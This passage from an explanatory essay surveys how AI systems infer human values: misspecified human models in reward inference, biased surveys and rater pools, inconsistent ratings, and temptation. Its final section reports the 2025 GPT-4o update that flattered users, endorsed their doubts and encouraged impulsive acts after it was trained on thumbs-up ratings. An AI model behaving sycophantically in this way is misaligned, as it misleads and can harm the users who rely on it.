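Real people are unlikely to be like this. The model stays nearly right only if the person rarely lands in the sliver, so the record would be very unlikely to occur. The proof also chooses the fixation to match the record, but a real bias does not depend on which actions someone recorded.

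The second result is more encouraging and applies when behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, the numbers θ that define the reward function. Roughly, as a parameter increases, the logarithm of an action's probability may rise to a peak and then fall, but may not rise again. A constant *c* measures how sharply it curves. If θ* is the truth, θ̃ is the estimate and *D* is the error of the human model, averaged over the situations the person encounters, then

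$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

The limit on the squared error is thus proportional to the error in the human model, so halving the limit on the distance requires a model with a quarter of the error. Improving the model lowers the limit, but collecting more observations does not, because the number of observations does not appear on the right-hand side.

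The bound can be loose. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues limit *D* in terms of the gap between the discount factor that the model assumes and the one people really use. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, their limit is 160, which is too high to guarantee much. Ordinary behaviour can also break the condition. They construct a task on a grid of nine squares where moving up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between. They warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anybody noticing.

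Hong and colleagues' experiments showed no such collapse. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards, and larger errors in the human model went with larger errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect play put the pad in the wrong place. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' actual style into the model. This is reassuring, although the system had to infer only one number.

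### Short-sighted people and unnoticed options

A human model can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They compared a system that knew the bias with one that treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational. Assuming Boltzmann-rationality sometimes led to worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

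In one example, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the small reward because the larger one is more than four steps away. A system that assumes the person has considered both infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Watching the same walk a hundred times makes the system more certain of this.

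Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a system whose human model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The model helped even when it mixed up two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on later rewards.

A system that correctly models people's bias can learn more about their values than it could if they were perfectly rational. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they did not. With four possible reward functions, watching the three-step planners resolved about half of the system's uncertainty,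 while watching the seven-step planners resolved about 0.3%. These gains depend on knowing the bias, which was given in the simulation but is not given for real people.

A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

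Some mistakes about which options a person had do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove this for cases where the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets of options, and where the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse. Any loss in one direction then equals the gain in the other. They also simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with patches of lava to avoid. They compared each robot with one that knew the true options, so a negative figure means that the mistake happened to help.

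| Was the best option open to the person? | How the robot's assumed options related to the real ones | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Each set contained options missing from the other | −0.001 |
| No | The robot included all the real options and some extra ones | 0.228 |
| No | Each set contained options missing from the other | 2.059 |

The high average in the bottom row came from a few very large losses. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, but the largest was nearly 25. In the worst cases, the person had only bad options and picked the least bad one, which was the worst option on the robot's list. The robot then concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of what the person actually wanted.

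Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards overestimating the options a person considered. The peanut example shows that this advice has limits. The robot's list included everything the shopper noticed, but the robot still learned the opposite of what the shopper wanted. In another of their experiments, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and this one extra option produced a loss of 0.666.

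### Watching the same person in different conditions

The woman's response to a single flood can distinguish two explanations that years of quiet storage could not. Suppose the effort of moving the boxes upstairs counts as −5 points, and she moves them. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she would do this about 98% of the time if she values owning the papers, and about 0.7% of the time if she would only hate to destroy them. This one observation therefore favours the first explanation by nearly 150 to 1, whereas the quiet years left the odds unchanged.

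The flood helps because it changes the consequences of leaving the boxes alone. Earlier research found that behaviour in as few as two environments can determine a reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to work out when a learned reward carries over to a new environment. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. The reward carries over if every change to it that leaves behaviour the same in all the observed environments also leaves behaviour the same in the new one. Observations from years without a flood fail this test, because some changes to the reward would leave behaviour the same in those years but alter it in a flood.

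When the condition fails, the expected loss in the new environment has two parts. Leaving out logarithms, Villin and colleagues prove a limit of the form

$$\frac{A}{N} + B$$

where *N* is the number of demonstrations. *A* depends partly on how many aspects of the reward the observed environments can reveal between them. *B* depends on how much the new environment turns on aspects that none of them reveals. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the first term and does nothing to the second. If the assumed β is wrong, the limit also includes an error that grows with how far the person falls short of the assumed behaviour.

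Villin and colleagues tested this with sets of ten simulated environments. The system saw 100 demonstrations in each set and then faced 1,000 new environments. When all ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, the worst-case loss was 0.182 after watching all 100 demonstrations in one environment and 0.032 after rotating through all ten. Letting the system choose where to watch next was only slightly better, at 0.029. Choosing helped much more in sets where some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual, with losses of 0.244 for a single environment, 0.196 for rotation and 0.126 for choosing. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, how the system picked them made little difference.

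They also tried sets of 100 mazes with rewards at three goals. A system that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took 100 in rotation. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated person wandered at random in these, which showed that no ordinary square was better than any other. This approach works when the environment is easy to rearrange, as in a driving simulator. An assistant can't flood the cellar to find out whether a woman loves her grandfather's diary, but it could ask her what she would do in a flood.

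### Learning from imperfect people

Different people can supply variety too, even if none of them is good at the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a human model such as Boltzmann rationality with an upper limit ε on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The system keeps only the reward functions under which every person's shortfall is at most ε.

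An extra person can never enlarge the remaining set. A sufficient condition for shrinking it is that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{Z}$$

where α is the share of the new person's behaviour that involves combinations of situation and action nobody had shown before, and *Z* is the number of combinations already covered. If the earlier people covered 100 combinations and the new one spends 20% of the time on others, ε has to be below 0.002. (The method scales rewards to add up to 1 over all combinations, so this is less strict than it looks.) Somebody who only repeats what others have done has an α of zero and cannot meet the condition, however skilled they are.

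Kim and colleagues prove that with enough coverage, the system can recover the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody comes close to that behaviour. The result requires that everyone share the same true reward function and that each person's ε be at least as large as their actual shortfall from the best behaviour. If an ε is too small, the system may exclude the true reward function. The method also never excludes a reward function that values everything equally, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe essentially the same absurd explanation, in which the person wants nothing. The system needs a further assumption to rule it out.

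When a person is still learning, their early choices partly reflect ignorance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers somebody whose average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero. If the person chooses repeatedly from the same options, a system that copies their previous choice loses at most one unit more in total than they do. But no method can reliably learn how large the rewards are, however long it watches, because somebody who has settled on a favourite picks it every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better than the alternatives.

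A system can learn more easily from someone who keeps making Boltzmann-style mistakes after working out what each option is worth. How often they pick the lesser options shows how much worse those options are, and the paper proves that averaging the choices recovers the size of the rewards, provided the system knows β and the sum of the rewards. These sizes matter when a system must weigh a small chance of a serious loss against a likely convenience.

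More observations under the same conditions reduce the error in what those conditions can reveal, while observations under a wider range of conditions can reveal more. A wider range can also expose a bad model of the human. For example, if someone moves the larger reward to within four steps of the short-sighted walker, the walker will go straight to it. A system that had inferred a preference for the smaller reward would not predict this. But some planner and reward function will always fit the new behaviour too, so inferring values from even the broadest evidence requires an assumption about how people choose.

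## Whose behaviour is observed

Everything the assistant knows about the family papers comes from watching one woman. If her brother and cousins also have a claim on the papers, her behaviour is evidence of what they want only to the extent that they agree with her. Watching her for another year would not reveal whether they do. Systems that serve a whole population have the same problem on a larger scale, because the people they observe are rarely a representative sample of the people they affect.

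### A quarter of a million answers worth ten

In spring 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was counting the doses. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and by mid-May its estimate of the share of adults with at least one dose was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses was 4 points off, and its 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

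Bradley and colleagues explained these errors with a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. The error of a survey's average is exactly

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between taking part and the answer, again across the whole population. In a random sample, taking part has nothing to do with the answer, so ρ is typically no larger than about one over the square root of the population size. The effective sample size is the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error:

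$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

The United States has about 255 million adults, so with 250,000 responses, *f*/(1 − *f*) is about 0.00098. If ρ is 0.01, the effective sample size is 0.00098/0.01², or about ten. When half the population is vaccinated, σ is 0.5 and the error is about 16 percentage points, the typical error of a random sample of ten people. After allowing for the survey's weights, Bradley and colleagues estimated that its effective sample size in April 2021 was below ten.

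Because only one adult in a thousand took part, a correlation as small as 0.01 means that, in a half-vaccinated population, vaccinated people were about twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. As long as that ratio holds, a survey ten times the size would get nearly the same wrong answer. The correlation would rise along with the fraction taking part, so the effective sample size would stay at about ten, while the reported margin of error would shrink from about 0.2 points to 0.06.

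Other surveys show the same pattern. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses a week but a median effective sample size of two. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against official vaccination rates and found statistically significant errors in 29. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. The poll's estimates of Trump's vote were off by more than ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but its errors were within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming.

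### What a biased sample can still measure

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Facebook survey, which they had helped to design, against an earlier draft that put its effective sample size at 20. They argued that any such figure applies only to estimating the national vaccination rate. They had built the survey to detect trends and compare places. To rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021 and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

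Yang and colleagues found that, in the US survey, the median effective sample size was 15 for the vaccination rate itself, about 2,000 for the gap between men and women, and about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. A bias shared by two figures cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other.

Bradley and colleagues objected that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Both findings can be true, because the median error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, and errors of that size in the same direction add up to nearly ten points over fourteen weeks. Similarly, an unrepresentative group of raters might reliably show that people prefer a new version of an answer to the old one, but give the wrong share of people who would object to both.

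Nobody keeps an official count of what people value, so a value-learning system cannot calculate ρ for its own data. It can still calculate how strong selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If 75% of participants approve of an act, the true share could be 60% if approvers were twice as likely as others to take part, and 50% if they were three times as likely. A system that needs only majority support can compare those ratios with what it knows about how people joined.

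### Who rates AI answers

Public datasets of human preferences differ greatly in how many people supplied them and where those people live.

| Dataset | People | Judgements per person | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | 5 to 20 rankings of four answers | People who don't read English |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Median of 67 comparisons | People in all other countries |
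| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 in many countries | Median of 19 comparisons | People who don't speak English |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | 115 | Average of about 1,470 comparisons | Unknown, since nobody balanced the group by age, gender or ethnicity |

In the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI chose because people might disagree about them. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to know English introduced selection bias, and that the ranking model had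 learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

A follow-up offers a limited check on how much the choice of participants mattered. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used criteria for good answers that the original participants had written or rated to score new answers. They then asked 685 of those participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank the new answers. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore predicted the newcomers' preferences about as well as those of the original participants. But 60% is not far above chance, and the newcomers had also chosen to take part.

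*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited English-speaking online workers, including two samples matched to the British and American censuses, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathers principles rather than ratings from the public. People contribute through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and developers then train a language model to follow the resulting list, called a constitution. People can raise concerns that no developer thought of, but only if someone with that concern joins.

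The Community Alignment dataset comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 people by age, gender and ethnicity.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the answers on offer can exclude people's values even when the raters are representative. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in all, using answers written to contrast religious and traditional beliefs with secular ones, or economic and physical security with personal autonomy. People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers almost entirely favoured secular values and personal autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's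 preference scores.

This narrowness limits what raters can reveal. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that expressed traditional values. Zhang and colleagues then replaced PRISM's human choices with those of a language model that always picked the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional belief. Training on these choices barely moved other models towards that value, because the sets contained so few suitable answers. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on choices from these sets expressed the target value better than their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

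The number of people also matters separately from the number of comparisons. HH-RLHF contains 169,352 comparisons, but even if its 115 raters had been a random sample of humanity, an estimate of the share of people who hold a given view would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) assert in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that true global representation requires 10 million to 100 million samples. A single yes-or-no question needs far fewer, since a random sample of 1,000 people gives the share answering yes to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a country or the world. A system that has to settle many questions needs a larger sample.

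### Many people and many issues

In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) works out how the number of observations needed grows. A system must choose a policy that settles many yes-or-no issues for a whole population. Each observation is one person's view on one issue. The person and the issue are both drawn at random, with more important issues drawn more often. A policy's score is the probability that its decision on an issue matches a person's view, when both are drawn in the same way.

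The system can calculate each policy's score only on its sample. If it picks the policy that does best there, part of that success may be luck, as when a politician tailors a message to the few voters in the room. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every available policy's sample score is within ε of its score in the population if the number of observations *m* satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,V\left(\ln V + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

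The constant *c* is unspecified. *V* is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the set of policies is. It is the largest number of issues for which the set includes a policy for every combination of yes and no answers. If a system can settle 100 issues independently, *V* is 100. Doubling *V* slightly more than doubles the number of observations required, and halving ε slightly more than quadruples it. The number required does not depend on the size of the population. With that many observations, the policy with the best sample score falls at most 2ε short of the best available policy.

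The proof relies on random sampling. With volunteers, the sample score converges to how well the policy suits people who volunteer, and the formula does not limit how far that can be from the population's score.

Even with a random sample, a policy can score well on Qiu's measure and still make a disastrous decision on a rare issue, just as a policy with a guarantee on its average reward can still cause rare disasters. It can also neglect a minority. If a tenth of the population disagrees with the rest about everything, the highest-scoring policy sides with the majority every time. For issues with three or more outcomes, Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting method meets a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions.

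### An average that nobody holds

Suppose somebody tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Half the raters choose a religious reply over a secular one nine times out of ten, and the other half choose the secular reply just as often. The pooled choices split evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two replies equal scores, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

If each person answered only once, a crowd of indifferent people would produce the same data as the divided crowd. Recording two such choices per person would distinguish the crowds. A person's two choices would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) in the divided crowd and 50% of the time in the indifferent one. This check can be run on PRISM and Community Alignment, but not on HH-RLHF, which does not record who made each choice.

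Freedman's model of the kidney survey depends on such a link because it treats each respondent's 28 choices as the product of one set of weights. But it assumes these weights follow a bell curve across respondents, so it would represent two opposed groups as one broad spread with most people in the middle.

Comparing options two at a time can hide a division that a choice among three would reveal. Suppose there is a third reply that mixes religious and secular comfort, and people always choose the reply they prefer. In one town, half the people rank the replies religious, mixed, secular, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair of replies splits evenly in both towns, so no number of anonymous one-off comparisons can distinguish the towns. If people pick a favourite from all three, nobody in the first town chooses the mixed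 reply, while a third of people in the second do. OpenAI's rankings of four answers can capture such differences, but not if a developer breaks the rankings into anonymous pairs.

A system that pools comparisons also adopts a voting rule, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that the usual training methods amount to the Borda count, which ranks options by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher score even though most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would win, so a developer can change the winning answer by adding one that nobody ranks first.

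B's victory is not obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks B last. More comparisons would not show whether that matters more than A's majority, because that is a question about fairness.

### When differences between people help

Disagreement can also speed up learning if the system knows which user made each choice. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies systems that tailor their answers to each user. Users judge answers by the same underlying features, such as warmth or detail, but weigh them differently, and the system has to learn both the features and the weights. If everyone weighs warmth and detail in the same proportion, their choices reveal only that combination. Users who weigh them differently help the system separate the two.

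Kang proves that a system acting on its current best estimate has a total regret that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs, if the users' weights together cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change somebody's best answer. If the weights miss any such direction, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for every learning method in a broad class.

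Diversity also helps a system that learns from a fixed dataset. The number of observations needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows as ln(1/ε), so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number needed. In an earlier analysis of systems that don't personalise, the number grows as 1/ε, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as many observations.

The proofs assume a fixed, finite set of users and a minimum gap between each user's best answer and the next. Diversity among the users in the data therefore does not guarantee good answers for people outside it. Kang also notes that the experimental evidence is mixed, and that some studies find personalised systems do no better than ordinary ones.

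### When a narrow sample is enough

Who should supply the evidence depends on how their answers will be used. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that raters sometimes only extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In that case, a few people who can predict the designers' verdicts are better than a cross-section of the public. For questions of fact, designers may want experts. A representative sample matters when they want to know what a community thinks. Coyne argues that it matters even more if the raters are to have authority over how the system behaves, because their claim to it rests partly on representing everyone else.

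A narrow sample also does less harm when nearly everybody agrees. In Meng's formula, σ shrinks towards zero as agreement becomes complete, and the error shrinks with it. Suppose 99% of people want a chatbot to admit uncertainty, and those who don't are half as likely to become raters. The sample then shows about 99.5% support, an error of half a percentage point. OpenAI's participants agreed strongly with the Model Spec's principles on honesty, humility and fairness, so a narrow sample is probably less risky for those principles than for political content.

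The same sample would still understate the dissenters by half. An error of half a percentage point hardly affects a chatbot's tone, but it could matter a great deal when an action would seriously harm the few who object.

Developers can correct some known gaps in a sample by weighting. Suppose half the population is religious but only 100 of 1,000 raters are. Giving each religious rater nine times the weight of the others restores the balance, but the estimate then depends heavily on those 100 people. By the standard formula, the weighted sample has an effective size of about 360, meaning it is about as precise as 360 equally weighted raters. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this older measure of effective sample size ignores any selection bias that remains after weighting. A stratified sample, which recruits 500 people from each group, avoids the loss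 of precision from weighting. Some developers instead fill such gaps with answers from a language model.

Both weighting and stratifying assume that the people who take part resemble the missing members of their own group. This assumption can fail badly, as it did in the vaccination surveys. The Census Bureau weighted its responses by education, race and ethnicity, among other things, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The poll's estimate became one point worse but was still only two points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time.

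Recruitment accounted for more of the difference. Ipsos invited people by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who were offline. When Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 of 995 respondents who came from this offline group, the estimated vaccination rate moved half a percentage point further from the official figure.

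## Short observation periods and long-run preferences

A record of one person's behaviour can mislead in the same way as a survey of volunteers, because it covers only some of the person's time. The assistant sorting the family papers watched the woman for one week, and anything unusual about that week could have affected every choice she made.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the week was so unusual that she would have discarded 90% of old letters even if she treasures the papers. As before, she discards 90% if she does not value the papers, and 30% in a normal week if she does. The chance of five discards in a row is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if she does not value the papers. If she does, it is

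$$0.8 \times 0.3^5 + 0.2 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.12$$

The five letters now favour indifference by about 5 to 1, instead of 243 to 1. More discards that week could not raise the odds above 5 to 1, because even a hundred discards are as likely in an unusual week as they are if she is indifferent. Five more discards in a second week would raise the odds to about 24 to 1, if one unusual week does not make another more likely.

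### Changing one's mind within a fortnight

In their kidney survey, Freedman and colleagues questioned each person only once. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to choose between fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order. Many participants dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

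When nearly all participants agreed on which patient should get the kidney, each person also gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On the four repeated pairs that divided participants, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Two answers from the same person conflict more often than that, because either could be the unusual one. Given how much participants varied, a person in the larger study who answered a divisive pair on two occasions would have contradicted themselves about one time in five.

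Haste does not seem to explain why participants sometimes departed from their usual choice. In the larger study, they took longer over those answers than over their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair of patients. They changed their answers most often when their other answers implied that the two patients were about equally deserving. Close choices like these can reveal a lot about how a person weighs one consideration against another, but a single answer is least reliable in such cases.

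Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate predictive model on each session. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. People therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The comparison probably exaggerates their inconsistency, because each single-session model learned from at most 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from up to ten times as many. Single-session models agreed only 88.6% of the time even for simulated participants who never wavered.

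Repeating a question helps if people's answers vary at random. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently each time, will give it in the majority of three answers 95% of the time and in the majority of five 98% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough when the answer is clear or little depends on it, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. Their participants had nothing at stake and mostly lived in the United States, so patients or surgeons might waver more or less. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used data from the same project in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*. They added a measure of consistency to a model that predicted people's choices, and its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse.

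### Answers without an opinion behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that survey researchers have known this for sixty years and that developers who train AI on human ratings have mostly ignored it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of such answers in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100.

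Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They judged that 25 of these involved no real opinion. For example, one person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 seemed to them to be opinions formed on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, and the classification rests on the researchers' judgement.

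Wording also affected the ratings. When a person in PluriHarms rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the two scores differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another request with the same meaning.

The harm from these errors depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose a typical rating differs by 20 points from the rater's settled view, and is too high as often as too low. The average of 100 independent ratings will be off by about 2 points, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.2. If tiredness also makes raters score everything 5 points too low, both averages will be about 5 points too low, and collecting more ratings from tired people will not fix that.

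When raters share errors on a given day, their combined ratings are less precise than the same number of independent ones. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 ratings are only about as precise as 20 independent ones. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward and affect many raters at once, but they have not yet tested this.

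In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half did. A system that learned from everyone would therefore be more permissive than one that learned only from consistent people. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The consistent raters may still be wrong. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may account for part of the link. Removing raters also changes whose values the system learns, and can easily reverse a verdict when only a few people rate each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They found that people's demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers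 would have to repeat some questions to identify inconsistent raters.

### Impulses and second thoughts

Repeating a question does not reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. Someone who eats too many crisps at every party and always regrets it is behaving consistently. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a well-meaning host sees the empty bowl and refills it.

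Their model splits a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The person looks at a stream of items, such as videos. After each one, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* on average, and the time spent on any item could have been worth *W* elsewhere. Each item also triggers the impulsive self with probability *p*, and the person then goes on to the next item whether or not the reflective self wants to. The average number of items in a session is

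$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the average net benefit to the reflective self is

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps the person there. The reflective self can foresee both and stays away if *S* is negative. The table shows the results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

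| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the person's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat more tempting | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from five items to ten cannot tell whether it has doubled the benefit to its users or eliminated it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform makes its content any more tempting, the user suddenly quits. But in this model, more tempting content may also be more valuable, in which case session length and benefit can rise together up to a point.

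Longer observation helps only a little here. The reflective self decides whether to come back, so regular visits show that the benefit is not negative. They don't show how large it is, because the person in the fourth row gains nothing and the person in the second row gains ten, yet both come back.

A system can do better if its model of humans allows for temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, the person prefers the $110, which counts as about $3.44, to the $100, which counts as about $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

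Only some people foresee such reversals. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The system calculates how well each of many combinations of preferences, discount rates, beliefs and random error explains the route.

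Evans and colleagues then gave the system three outings by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. Under a model that ignored temptation, the inferred preference was for doughnuts. Their model, which accounted for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to 50%, so three outings were not enough to establish the person's preference. The example shows that counting choices can mislead, and that a detour to avoid temptation may be more informative than giving in to it. Even the detour is not conclusive, since a person might take the same route because they wrongly believe that a noodle shop along the way is open.

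### Approval now and regret later

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

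Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well. Within three days it concluded that releasing the update had been a mistake. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

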